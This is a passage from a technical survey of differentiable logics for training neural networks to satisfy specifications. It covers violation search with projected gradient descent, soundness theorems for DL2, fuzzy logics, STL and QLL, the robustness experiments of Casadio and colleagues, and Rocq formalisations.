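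Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 framework builds the region from the precondition P with a few rules. A bound on one coordinate gives a box that restricts that coordinate and leaves the others at their full range, which usually comes from the data. "And" takes the intersection of two regions, "or" takes their union, and "not" takes the complement. The intersection of two boxes is a box, unless it is empty. The union of two boxes usually isn't a box, so a search has to visit each box in the union and keep the worst input it finds.

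The ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The distance and the aircraft's own speed therefore get new lower bounds, the intruder's speed gets a new upper bound, and the two angles keep their full range. (The framework paper prints the 60 among the lower bounds, which would select fast intruders instead of slow ones.)

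Fischer and colleagues explain why leaving P inside the formula and handling it through the loss works badly. The search would then minimise a sum of two terms, one for how far the input lies outside the region and one for how far the network is from breaking the rule. The terms can differ greatly in size, and a gradient method tends to reduce one and make little progress on the other. Projecting the input back into the region makes the first term exactly zero, and the projection takes little computation for boxes, balls and line segments.

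The rules need constant bounds. If the lower limit on one coordinate depends on another coordinate, as in the original rules for a drone controller that Flinkow and colleagues studied, the region has a slanted edge and no box matches it. The smallest box around the region also contains inputs that P excludes, and training on them penalises the network for behaviour that the specification allows.

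### One training step

A training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and the box that belongs to each.
2. Pick a starting input in each box, often at random.
3. Hold the weights fixed and compute how the logical loss changes with each coordinate of the input. Move every coordinate by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a coordinate leaves the box, set it back to the nearest bound.
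4. Repeat the third step a few dozen times, try several starting inputs, and keep the input with the highest loss.
5. Hold that input fixed, compute the gradient of the total loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The third and fourth steps are called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the search increases the loss. For example, the input region might be a box in which the first coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. The search is at (0.95, 0.3), where the slopes of the loss are 2 and −0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The step uses only the signs of the slopes, so the search moves to (1.05, 0.2), and the projection brings it back to (1, 0.2).

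PGD can fail if the step size is wrong, so Flinkow and colleagues use Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts the step size during the search. For their MNIST experiment in the 2025 framework, they ran 20 iterations from each of 30 starting points. This requires up to 600 gradient computations per image before each weight update, compared with one in ordinary training.

The fifth step treats the violating input as fixed, although the worst input in the box changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem (1967) justifies this. It states that the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the input where the maximum occurs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) relies on the theorem for robustness training. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold, because ReLUs make the loss's gradient discontinuous and PGD finds a local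 maximum rather than the true one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges the second problem but points to good results in practice. The 2017 paper argues more carefully that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the input found is the worst one. The update therefore reduces the violation that the search found, but other violations in the box may remain.

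### Adversarial training as a special case

Image researchers used this scheme before differentiable logics. The general objective becomes standard adversarial training when the region is a small cube around each image, the logical loss is cross-entropy, and there is no separate prediction loss. Cross-entropy can be the logical loss because it equals the QLL loss, with p = 1, of the rule "the true class has the highest score". If cross-entropy is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half, so it must have the highest score.

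With a global region, such as the one in the ACAS Xu rule, the box is the same for every training example and may contain none of them. The search needs no label and can start anywhere in the box. The sides of the box may also have different units. A step of 1 is negligible for a distance of tens of thousands of feet but is about a sixth of a full circle for an angle in radians, so the step size has to fit each side. (Fischer and colleagues use "global training" more loosely, for any training on inputs outside the training set, including inputs in a small cube around an image.)

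The compound postcondition "clear of conflict is never the worst" is an "or" of four comparisons, one for each other advisory, so an input violates it only if "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as all four of the others. Under the plain minimum and maximum, the loss is the smallest of the four score gaps, and the search raises whichever gap is smallest at the time.

### Why a low training loss proves nothing about the region

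A very small network shows how a search can miss a violation. It has one input x between 0 and 4, and the score of class 1 minus the score of class 0 is

g(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x) − 2,

which two ReLUs can compute. The property is that class 1 never scores higher than class 0, so g must not exceed 0. It holds for x up to 3 and fails beyond that, and the worst violation is g = 1 at x = 4. A search that starts at 0.5 and climbs g goes the wrong way. It moves left to x = 0, where g is −1, and stops at the edge of the box. Judged by this search, the property holds with room to spare, but it fails on a quarter of the region.

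Any input PGD finds lies in the region, so its loss is a lower bound on the region's worst loss. Training reduces this lower bound, but the worst loss may not fall. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues call it an upper bound in one place and, correctly, a lower bound in another. The difference matters because an upper bound in the "true" range of a sound logic would prove the property for the whole region. Some other training methods do compute upper bounds.

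A longer search can find violations that a shorter one misses, so Flinkow and colleagues double the number of iterations when they test a network after training.

### Flat losses give the search no direction

Some logics can keep the search from finding a violation. In the small network, a search might start at x = 2, where g is −1 and the property holds. A logic that uses g itself as the loss, such as QLL, has a slope of 1 there, so the search climbs to the worst violation at x = 4. DL2 replaces negative values with 0, so its loss is flat at 0 from x = 0 to x = 3 and the search stays at x = 2.

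With a random starting point and small steps, the search on g finds the violation 75% of the time, and the DL2 search finds it 25% of the time. Two random starts give the search on g a 94% chance of finding it, and the DL2 search needs ten to match that. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, the violating part may be so small that random starts hardly ever land in it.

Fuzzy logics have the same defect, because a comparison that holds has a degree of truth of exactly 1. In DL2, "or" makes the defect worse. For the "clear of conflict" rule, the product of the four losses is 0 as long as any one comparison holds, so the search has no gradient to follow until all four fail.

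The original DL2 system largely avoids this. Fischer and colleagues have the search minimise the loss of the negated property, which is positive and has a slope while the property holds. In the small network, that search would move from 2 to just past 3 and stop there, because the negated property is then true and its loss is 0. Training would therefore use a tiny violation instead of the worst one. The later implementations by Flinkow and colleagues maximise the DL2 loss of the property itself, which is flat while the property holds. The flatness that they attribute to DL2 therefore comes partly from how they run the search.

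An experiment in the QLL paper shows how much a search can miss when its loss is flat. Flinkow and colleagues used DL2 to train five networks on MNIST to keep the true class's score at 0.7 or more when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. This rule is a single comparison, so the DL2 and QLL losses differ only in DL2's cut-off at 0. On these networks, an attack using the DL2 loss found no violations near any test image, while one using the QLL loss found violations near 37% of the images on average. Networks trained with QLL withstood both attacks on every image, but this result combines two effects, because DL2's cut-off hampers the search and also stops the weight updates once the property holds at the input found.

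Training with a score that keeps its slope when a property holds does not always protect a network against other attacks. On the rule that separates clothes from shoes, networks trained with the STL score, which keeps its slope, had a constraint security of 99.8% against an attack that used the same score, but only about 56% against the QLL attack. Part of the reason may be that the STL score's gradient can point in a different direction from the gradient of the plain maximum.

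### Four definitions of robustness

The objective and the search work for any property with a suitable region, which leaves the engineer to decide what to train for. For image classifiers the usual answer is "robustness", but Casadio and colleagues found four different properties under that name. Each one makes a demand on every input x within ε of an image x₀:

| Definition | Demand on every such x |
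|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The output for the true class is above a threshold η |
| Standard robustness | f(x) differs from f(x₀) by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | f(x) differs from f(x₀) by at most L times the distance from x to x₀ |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because x is never farther than ε from x₀. Standard robustness doesn't imply Lipschitz robustness, because it allows the output to change by δ after a tiny change to the input. If the outputs are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, because only one class can have more than half the probability. Neither standard nor Lipschitz robustness implies or follows from either form of classification robustness.

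Standard and Lipschitz robustness do not refer to the true label, and a network that gives the same output for every image satisfies both perfectly. Casadio and colleagues prefer them because the prediction loss can then handle accuracy and the logical loss stability, whereas a rule about the true label penalises a wrong answer twice. Standard robustness does complicate the search. The change in output is zero at x₀, its minimum, so it has no useful slope there and the search must start elsewhere in the cube.

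Casadio and colleagues then tested whether training for one definition helps with another. They used Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs, and networks with one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs. For each dataset, they gave one network only ordinary training and trained the others with an added DL2 loss for one of the definitions, using PGD to search for violations, with ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10. They did not train for classification robustness because the "highest score" operation is not differentiable. The QLL experiments later avoided this problem by comparing the scores in pairs.

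Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex, then checked 200 test images. The table gives the percentage for which it proved each property.

| Property proved | Ordinary training | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, clothes | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Standard, clothes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Lipschitz, clothes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classification, signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
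| Standard, signs | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Lipschitz, signs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lipschitz training gave far more proofs of standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one. A simpler possible explanation is that the Lipschitz network was trained with a limit on output change that was at least ten times tighter. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz rule limited the change to 1 at the edge of the cube, while the standard rule allowed 10. Training for standard robustness with δ = 1 would have distinguished between the two explanations.

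The other supposed confirmation is much weaker. Training for strong classification robustness raised the share of images proved classification robust from 1.5% to 2.0% on clothes and from 0.5% to 1.0% on signs, a gain of one image out of 200 in each case. The theory does not predict a gain here anyway. Marabou could not handle probabilities, so these networks output scores between −100 and 100, and a true class with a score of 0.6 passes the threshold of 0.52 even if another class scores 50.

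The gap between 100% and 34% for the Lipschitz network on clothes arises because the proof of standard robustness guarantees the label only when the true class leads by more than 20. If every score can move by up to 10, the true class can fall by 10 while another rises by 10.

Casadio and colleagues also attacked larger versions of the networks, with 100 hidden units. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness withstood both standard and Lipschitz attacks better than the one trained for standard robustness. Training for strong classification robustness gave no extra protection against standard attacks. Adding two perturbed copies of each image to the training data, instead of searching for violations during training, left the networks easier to attack than ordinary training did. On an 18-layer network, the copies helped, but less than any method that searched for violations during training.

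## What the soundness theorems prove and where they stop

Each search of an input region returns one input, and training uses the logical loss at that input. A soundness theorem relates this loss to whether the formula holds there. The relation is tighter in some logics than in others, and none of the theorems covers the inputs that the search missed.

### DL2: a loss of exactly zero

Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss of a formula is 0 if and only if the formula holds. The proof goes rule by rule. The loss for a ≤ b is max(a − b, 0), which is 0 exactly when a is at most b. DL2 adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or", which preserves this property in compound formulas. It handles "not" by moving it inwards, which gives an equivalent formula. DL2 is therefore sound and complete at any single input, provided the arithmetic is exact.

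*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* objects that this is of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. It adds that the theorem doesn't explain why lowering the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying the property.

Because of the cut-off in its comparison rule, DL2 gives a loss of exactly 0 to every input at which the comparisons hold, such as the one with scores (3, 1, 0). DL2's query language depends on this. A user can ask, for instance, for an image that one network classifies as an 8 and another as a 9. The system lowers the loss of these conditions until it reaches 0 or time runs out, and it answered a number of such queries within seconds, even for a large image classifier. By the soundness theorem, any input with a loss of 0 meets every condition. Likewise, if the search for violations finds an input at which the negated property has a loss of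 0, that input is a real violation.

The objection does apply to equalities. In one of the DL2 paper's examples, a network generates images of galaxies, and its output pixels should add up to the same total as its input pixels. The loss is the difference between the totals, which training can shrink but will hardly ever make exactly 0. The average loss over a batch of training examples seldom reaches 0 either, since a single violation keeps it positive. In these cases the theorem shows only that the property fails somewhere.

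### What a small loss still guarantees

The rules give more information than the theorem does. Suppose the DL2 loss is t, a small positive number.

If the formula is an "and", its loss t is the sum of the losses of its parts. None of these losses is negative, so each part fails by at most t. When the scores are probabilities and t is 0.01, no comparison fails by more than one percentage point.

If the formula is an "or" of two parts, t is their product. The smaller loss is then at most √t, because two numbers above √t would have a product above t. With n parts, the smallest loss is at most the n-th root of t. The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows:

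| Formula with a DL2 loss of 0.01 | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| "And" of any number of parts | Every part fails by at most 0.01 |
| "Or" of 2 parts | Some part fails by at most 0.1 |
| "Or" of 4 parts, such as the ACAS Xu rule about "clear of conflict" | Some part fails by at most 0.32 |
| "Or" of 500 parts, such as "eventually" over 500 time steps | Some part fails by at most 0.99 |

These bounds are the best possible, because an "and" reaches its bound when one part fails by t and the others hold, and an "or" reaches its bound when all its parts fail equally. For a nested formula, the bounds apply from the outside in. If "(A and B) or C" has a loss of t, then either A and B each fail by at most √t, or C fails by at most √t.

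An engineer who wants s₁ ≤ s₀ can use this by training on a slightly stricter property, such as s₁ + 0.1 ≤ s₀. Any loss up to 0.1 on the stricter property guarantees that the original holds at that input. For an "or" of two parts, each with a margin of 0.1, the guarantee holds only for losses up to 0.01.

The bounds also partly address the complaint that the theorem does not explain why lowering the loss helps. As the loss approaches 0, the formula must get closer to being true, but a single training step can lower the loss without bringing the formula closer. Suppose the two parts of an "or" fail by 0.5 and 10, and a step changes both failures to 1. The loss falls from 5 to 1, but the part that was closest to being true now fails by 1 instead of 0.5. With an "and", a step that changes failures of 5 and 0 to 2 and 2 lowers the loss from 5 to 4 but breaks a comparison that used to hold.

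### A common semantics for six logics

DL2 states its theorem in its own notation, and fuzzy logics and STL each have theirs. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* puts them all into one language so that one definition of soundness can apply to each. The language has types for numbers, truth values and fixed-length vectors, so a type checker can reject a specification that refers to the eleventh score of a ten-class network. Arithmetic, vectors and networks have the same meaning in every logic. Each logic then supplies its range of truth values, the values for "true" and "false", and its rules for comparisons and connectives. Higher values are truer in every logic, so DL2's losses are negated and range from minus infinity to 0.

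The language includes "for every x" even when x ranges over a continuous region. The paper attaches a probability distribution to x and takes the limit of the formula's expected value in a ball around the worst x as the ball's radius shrinks to 0. The printed definition mistakenly integrates over the ball without dividing by the ball's probability, so for any ordinary distribution the result is 0 whatever the formula. In the version of DL2 used there, 0 means true, so every "for every" statement would be true. Dividing by the probability gives the value at the worst x, which must be the intended meaning.

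In this framework, a logic is sound if every formula with the value "true" is provable in Gentzen's LJ, a standard proof system, and complete if every provable formula has that value. The paper gives pen-and-paper proofs that DL2, Gödel's logic and the product logic are sound, and computer-checked versions came later. It has no soundness proof for the Łukasiewicz and Yager logics because the attempts failed, which it attributes to their implication operators.

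The "or" in the Łukasiewicz and Yager logics is enough to break soundness. Under the comparison rule that divides by the size of the numbers, the two parts of the false statement "5 ≤ 4 or 5 ≤ 3" have degrees of truth of 0.89 and 0.75. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds them and caps the sum at 1, so the statement counts as completely true. Yager's "or" with r = 2 also gives 1 after capping. The tanh comparison has the same problem for narrower misses, such as "3.1 ≤ 3 or 3.2 ≤ 3".

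The soundness results for Gödel's logic and the product logic depend on reading "if A then B" as "not A or B". Under the residual reading, an implication is completely true whenever B is at least as true as A. For example, in "if 5 ≤ 3 is false, then 5 ≤ 4", the premise is true but has degree 0.25, and the conclusion is false but has degree 0.89. The implication therefore gets degree 1 even though it is false, so the soundness theorem no longer holds.

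That premise also shows why the fuzzy logics are incomplete. "Not 5 ≤ 3" is true, but its degree of truth is only 0.25, because "5 ≤ 3" is false by a modest amount and so has a degree of 0.75. When such a statement involves a network's outputs, training keeps penalising the network for a requirement it already meets.

The finding that STL is "neither sound nor complete" depends mostly on how truth is defined. The paper represents "true" as infinity, which no comparison between finite numbers reaches. Varnai and Dimarogonas instead intended a score of 0 or more to mean that the formula holds. Their score meets this standard except at exactly 0, where the formula's negation also scores 0 and both count as true.

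The paper then checks the logics against a list of properties that a designer might want. Most of them concern "and":

| Property | Meaning | Logics that have it, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothness | The value never jumps, and its slopes do not jump where a single part is the least true | DL2, product, STL |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying every part by a positive number multiplies the whole by it | DL2, Gödel, STL |
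| Shadow-lifting | Improving any part improves the whole | DL2, product, STL |
| Idempotence | "A and A" has the same value as A | Gödel, STL |
| Commutativity | The order of the parts does not matter | All six |
| Associativity | The grouping of the parts does not matter | All except STL |
| Quantifier commutativity | "For every x, A and B" has the same value as "for every x, A, and for every x, B" | Gödel |
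| Soundness | The value "true" implies that the formula is provable | DL2, Gödel, product |

Two of the entries don't match the paper's definitions. Gödel's "and" should count as weakly smooth, because the plain minimum has constant slopes wherever one part is strictly the smallest. The STL score has shadow-lifting as Varnai and Dimarogonas defined it, at points where all the parts are equal. But it fails the paper's version, which requires a positive slope at every point where the parts are non-zero, because the STL loss can rise when one part becomes truer.

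Quantifier commutativity affects whether the search for the worst loss can handle each part of a conjunction separately. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1, A fails by x, and B fails by 1 − x. DL2 adds the two losses, so the loss of "A and B" is 1 at every x. Searching separately for the worst loss of A and of B gives 1 each, for a total of 2. If conjunction takes the maximum of the two losses instead, joint and separate searches both give 1.

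### No "and" can have every property

None of the six logics combines associativity, idempotence and shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed with a short example that no "and" can. Compare the lists of values

1, 1, 1 + ε and 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε,

where ε is a small positive number. Associativity lets us group the equal values, and idempotence lets us merge them. Both lists then reduce to "1 and 1 + ε", so they must have the same value. But the lists differ only in the middle part, which is higher in the list on the right, and with shadow-lifting the whole should be higher too.

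That last step needs slightly more justification than the original provides, because shadow-lifting concerns only points where all the parts are equal. If the "and" is differentiable at (1, 1, 1), its slope there with respect to the middle part is a positive number c. Raising the middle part by ε then raises the whole by about cε, with an error that shrinks faster than ε. For small enough ε the values differ, which contradicts the equality.

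Flinkow and colleagues use a stronger version of shadow-lifting in the QLL paper, in which the "and" must be strictly increasing in each part everywhere. The proof then needs no calculus. Write a ∗ b for "a and b". By idempotence and associativity,

a ∗ b = (a ∗ a) ∗ b = a ∗ (a ∗ b).

Because a ∗ y is different for every y, it follows that b = a ∗ b. The same argument from the other side, a ∗ b = a ∗ (b ∗ b) = (a ∗ b) ∗ b, gives a = a ∗ b. So a = b for any two values, which is impossible.

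According to *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, the original proof fails in its framework, and the result is still a conjecture. With the step about ε filled in, the proof works for any "and" that is differentiable where its parts are equal.

Some statements of the theorem leave out idempotence. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues state that no "and" can be both associative and shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas used the same wording when they introduced the result, although their example relies on idempotence. The claim is false without that condition. DL2's sum is associative and shadow-lifting, with a slope of 1 for every part, but it isn't idempotent, since a + a is 2a. The product logic and QLL also lack idempotence, while the STL score lacks associativity and Gödel's logic lacks shadow-lifting.

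Without idempotence, repeating a requirement changes the loss. If a DL2 specification contains the same comparison twice, perhaps because two engineers each added it, that comparison's weight in training doubles. In QLL, the repetition instead adds (ln 2)/p to the comparison's loss, or about 0.14 when p = 5.

Varnai and Dimarogonas also proved that no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth at once. Here soundness means that the sign of the score shows whether the formula holds. If one part scores exactly 0 and the other is positive, the whole must score 0 by continuity, because its sign changes when the sign of the first part does. This is true however small the positive part is, so the slope at (0, 0) with respect to either part is 0. If the "and" is smooth, its score at (ε, ε) must then be much smaller than ε when ε is small, but idempotence requires it to be exactly ε.

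Varnai and Dimarogonas's score is sound and idempotent but has a kink. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a score that is idempotent and smooth but not sound. The score serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. The paper argues that learning will eventually produce the right behaviour whether or not the sign is correct. That is plausible because a reward only has to increase as behaviour improves, but the sign of the score no longer reliably shows whether the controller did its task.

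### Averages over the classical laws

In the 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, a classical law has an average degree of truth of 1 if the fuzzy logic preserves it perfectly.

If A has truth value a, Gödel's logic gives "A or not A" the value max(a, 1 − a), which falls to 0.5 at a = 0.5 and averages 0.75. The product logic gives 1 − a + a², which averages 0.83. Łukasiewicz's logic gives a + (1 − a), which is always 1. But Łukasiewicz's logic averages only 0.75 on "A is equivalent to A and A", because it gives "A and A" the value max(2a − 1, 0).

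Łukasiewicz's logic had the highest average over all 22 laws, 0.93, yet it gives the false statement "5 ≤ 4 or 5 ≤ 3" a degree of truth of 1. The logic that combines minimum, maximum and "not A or B" averaged only 0.75, but it is sound. The integrals measure something like average completeness. They cannot detect a false formula with a high value because they cover only formulas that are always true. The averages depend on the choice of laws, so Flinkow and colleagues treat them only as an indicator. DL2 cannot be scored because it has no numerical rule for "not" and its basic statements are comparisons instead of degrees of truth.

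### QLL: sound at infinite hardness

QLL counts a value of 0 or below as true. Flinkow and colleagues proved that this rule agrees with ordinary logic at infinite hardness, where the soft "and" and "or" become the plain maximum and minimum. The maximum of two values is at most 0 exactly when both are, and the minimum is at most 0 exactly when at least one is.

The theorem holds by definition for "not" and "implies". Flinkow and colleagues define "A implies B" in a stricter sense specific to QLL, so a value above 0 does not show that the "if cat, then dog over frog" rule, as most people would read it, fails. They define "not A" to be true when the value of A is at least 0, so A and "not A" are both true when the value is exactly 0.

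Training uses a finite hardness, and there the theorem fails because the soft "or" can make a false statement look true. With p = 5, an "or" whose two parts each fail by 0.05 has the value

−(1/5) ln(e^(−0.25) + e^(−0.25)) = 0.05 − (ln 2)/5,

or about −0.09. This reads as true although both parts are false. Łukasiewicz's "or" made the same kind of mistake by letting two near misses add up to a success. DL2's product cannot do that, because two positive numbers never multiply to 0.

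An "or" of n parts that all fail by the same amount counts as true if that amount is below ln(n)/p. With p = 5, the limit is 0.14 for two parts, 0.28 for four and 1.24 for 500. A robot that misses its target by 1.2 metres at each of 500 time steps would count as having reached it.

Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they prove no bound linking the soft loss to whether the property holds. A bound at a single input is easy to derive. The soft minimum of n values is never more than ln(n)/p below the plain minimum, so if the soft "or" is at or below −ln(n)/p, at least one part holds. For two parts and p = 5, a value of −0.14 is enough. In a formula built from "and" and "or", the ln(n)/p allowances for nested "ors" add up, and "and" needs none because its error is on the safe side. A bound for the whole input region is much harder, since it would have to cover inputs that no one has evaluated.

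The failure at finite hardness doesn't affect the properties in the QLL experiments. Three of the four contain no "or". The other one concerns photographs of a die and requires the network to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. For one pair, the formula is "(A or B) and (not A or not B)". If a and b are the QLL values of A and B, and X = e^(pa) and Y = e^(pb), the value of the formula works out as

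(1/p) ln((1 + XY) / (X + Y)).

This is at most 0 when 1 + XY ≤ X + Y, or equivalently (1 − X)(1 − Y) ≤ 0. This holds exactly when one of a and b is at most 0 and the other is at least 0, so the errors of the soft "or" and the soft "and" cancel at every hardness. Joining the pairs with another soft "and" preserves the guarantee, so for all four properties a loss of 0 or below did guarantee the property at the given input.

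### Loss as a degree of provability

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* gives a meaning to every value of the QLL loss, including those at which the formula is false. In ordinary logic, a statement either has a proof or doesn't. In the paper's system, each axiom has a strength between 0 and infinity, and each proof rule combines the strengths of its premises into a strength for its conclusion. A statement's degree of provability is the strength of its strongest proof.

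When the statement is about a network at a particular input, the network's outputs become axioms. A score sᵢ enters with strength e^(−sᵢ). A comparison such as s₁ ≤ s₀ then has strength e^(s₀ − s₁), which is above 1 if the comparison holds with room to spare and below 1 if it fails. With p = 1, the rule for "or" adds two strengths u and v, and the rule for "and" gives

1 / (1/u + 1/v).

The paper's adequacy theorem states that the degree of provability equals e^(−loss). The scores (1, 3, 2) illustrate it. The two comparisons in "class 0 has the highest score" have strengths of e^(−2) and e^(−1), or 0.135 and 0.368. The rule for "and" combines them into 0.099, and the loss of about 2.31 from the earlier calculation gives the same number, since e^(−2.31) is about 0.099. For the scores (3, 1, 0), the degree is about 5.4 and the loss about −1.69. A loss of 0 corresponds to a degree of 1. (One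 equation in the paper swaps the symbols for the soft "and" and the soft "or", so its table of operations is the safer guide.)

So a lower loss always means a higher degree of provability, which no earlier theorem about a differentiable logic established. The proof rules are also useful in themselves, because a proof that involves no particular network gives a bound for all of them. If the step from A to B has strength k, the loss of B is at most the loss of A minus ln k, for every network and input. With p = 1, for example, the step from "A or A" to A has strength 1/2. The loss of A is therefore at most ln 2 higher than the loss of "A or A", and the soft minimum gives exactly this difference. If the step from A to B has strength at least 1, B's loss never exceeds A's, so training that lowers the loss of A also lowers a ceiling on the loss of B.

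In this system, any proof that uses an intermediate lemma can be rewritten without it, with no loss of strength, so a computer needs to check only finitely many proofs to find the strongest one. As the hardness grows, the degrees of provability converge to those of the hard logic. DL2 and the STL score came without proof rules.

But the theorem relates the loss to a proof system that uses the same arithmetic and takes the network's outputs as axioms, not to the yes-or-no property that a verifier checks. The paper describes the rest of the proof as an easy induction. At p = 5, the "or" whose parts both fail by 0.05 has a degree of provability of e^0.09, about 1.09, which is above the level of 1 that corresponds to a loss of 0.

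The paper discusses two thresholds for turning a degree into a yes or a no, and each has a drawback. If every degree above 0 counts as true, the system proves the same statements as ordinary linear logic at every hardness. But when a network's scores are finite, a comparison that fails by 1,000 points still has a positive degree, so it counts as true. If only degrees of 1 or more count as true, the results match what an engineer means, but this threshold works only at infinite hardness. The paper uses the threshold of 0 for the yes-or-no result it derives from its adequacy theorem.

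The theorem covers only propositional formulas, which contain no "for every x" over a continuous region. It does cover a statement about every class or every pixel, because that can be written as a long "and". The search handles "for every image in the box", so the theorem applies only to the input that the search returns. It therefore does not explain why, in the experiments of Flinkow and colleagues, networks trained with QLL passed formal verification more often than others. They call their inability to explain QLL's behaviour adequately their biggest limitation.

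The plan in the adequacy paper is to add soft quantifiers, which would replace "for every" with an integral over a probability distribution. Like the soft "and", they would probably be accurate only at a high hardness. Suppose a property holds by a margin of 1 everywhere in a region except in one millionth of it, where it fails by 1. The natural soft version of "for every" is (1/p) times the logarithm of the average of e^(p × loss), where p is the hardness. With p = 5 this is about −1, which would indicate that the property holds comfortably. The hardness has to exceed about 13.8 before the value turns positive. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, the violations might fill only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it, and the hardness would then have to exceed 230.

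## Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program in which a person writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. The program checks every step and rejects any proof that skips one.

Soundness proofs for differentiable logics are well suited to checking by computer, because they consist of many similar cases and a person can easily overlook the one that differs. In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to redo the pen-and-paper results of *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, which several of them had also written. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* extends the work from about 4,300 lines of Rocq to about 9,400.

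### Formulas that carry their type

In Rocq, every expression in a specification has a type, such as "vector of 10 numbers" or "formula", and Rocq rejects any expression whose types don't match. The type of a formula also records which connectives the logic defines. DL2 has no numerical rule for "not", so the type of its formulas marks "not" as undefined, and Rocq rejects formulas such as "not (A and B)". The neural network appears as an arbitrary function from one vector to another, so the theorems hold for every network.

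Each logic needs one function that turns formulas into real numbers. Affeldt and colleagues wrote the formula for standard robustness (the output changes by at most δ) once, and applying any logic's function to it gives the loss for that logic. They negate DL2's losses so that higher values are truer. DL2's "or" multiplies these values, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so it needs an extra sign that depends on the number of parts.

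The extended version also changes some of the logics. It gives each one except the STL score a second "and" and "or", the plain minimum and maximum, and it replaces DL2's implication. With L(A) for the DL2 loss of A, the new loss of "if A then B" is

max(L(B) − L(A), 0).

Under the earlier rule, a network that gives "cat" at least 0.5 should rank "dog" at least as high as "frog". If it gives cat 0.6, dog 0.1 and frog 0.3, the premise holds and the conclusion fails by 0.2, so the new loss is 0.2. A small change to the cat probability doesn't affect this loss, whereas the original DL2 loss had its largest gradient on that probability. The new loss therefore removes the incentive to satisfy the rule vacuously by lowering the cat probability below 0.5. However, like QLL's implication, the new implication penalises some implications that are true. The theorems about it do not apply to the implication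 that Fischer and colleagues defined.

### Which logics have which properties

The table combines the two versions. "Sound" means, as in the 2024 version, that a formula with a value in the "true" range is true in ordinary logic.

| Logic | Sound | Associative "and" | Idempotent "and" | Shadow-lifting | Sound proof rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no | yes |
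| Yager | no | yes | no | no | unknown |
| Product | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | yes, without "not" | yes | no | yes | yes, but not for its product "or" |
| STL score | yes, without "not" | no | yes | yes | none proposed |
| STL with plain minimum | not covered | yes | yes | no | yes, without "not" |

Rocq has checked counterexamples for idempotence. In Łukasiewicz's logic, for instance, the formula "1 = 2" has a degree of truth of 2/3, but "1 = 2 and 1 = 2" has only 1/3. The failures of shadow-lifting are proved only on paper. Neither version includes the impossibility theorem, weak smoothness or scale invariance.

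The last column comes from the extended version and uses "sound" in another sense. A proof system derives conclusions from premises, and its rules are sound if a derivable conclusion is never less true than its premises taken together. For DL2, a derivation of C from A and B guarantees

L(C) ≤ L(A) + L(B)

for every network and every input. Ordinary logic lets a proof use a premise twice, but DL2 cannot allow this. If A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 2, then B is no less true than "A and A" but less true than A alone.

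These rules relate one loss to another. They don't establish that a formula with a perfect loss is true, and the extended version leaves that kind of soundness to future work. The 2024 theorems don't establish it for the newer definitions in the extended version, because its fuzzy logics use residual implications, which can give a false statement a degree of truth of 1.

The "unknown" for Yager's logic looks easier to resolve than the extended version suggests. It argues that "(A implies B) or (B implies A)", which should always be completely true, gets only 0.86 when A and B both have a degree of 0.5 and r = 2. The calculation uses "not A or B" for "A implies B", and the correct result is 0.71. Under the residual implication that the same paper assigns to Yager's logic, one of the two implications always has degree 1, so the objection no longer applies. The paper also notes that Yager's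 logic is isomorphic to Łukasiewicz's, meaning that relabelling the degrees of truth turns one into the other, so the Łukasiewicz rules should carry over.

### Claims that needed correcting or restricting

The work in Rocq exposed gaps in two earlier papers.

- **Yager's logic.** Affeldt and colleagues had tried to prove it sound on paper by analogy with the other fuzzy logics. It includes Łukasiewicz's logic, which is unsound, as the special case r = 1.
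- **Comparisons in fuzzy logics.** The pen-and-paper work took for granted that comparisons always have degrees between 0 and 1, and this was wrong. The rule in Rocq divides the difference of two numbers by the size of their sum. For "3 ≤ −1" this gives 1 − 4/2 = −1, so the rule replaces negative results with 0. It treats numbers such as 2 and −2 separately, because their sum is 0.
- **Shadow-lifting of the STL score.** Varnai and Dimarogonas sketched a proof for the formula that applies when every margin is positive. They did not treat the formula for a negative smallest margin.
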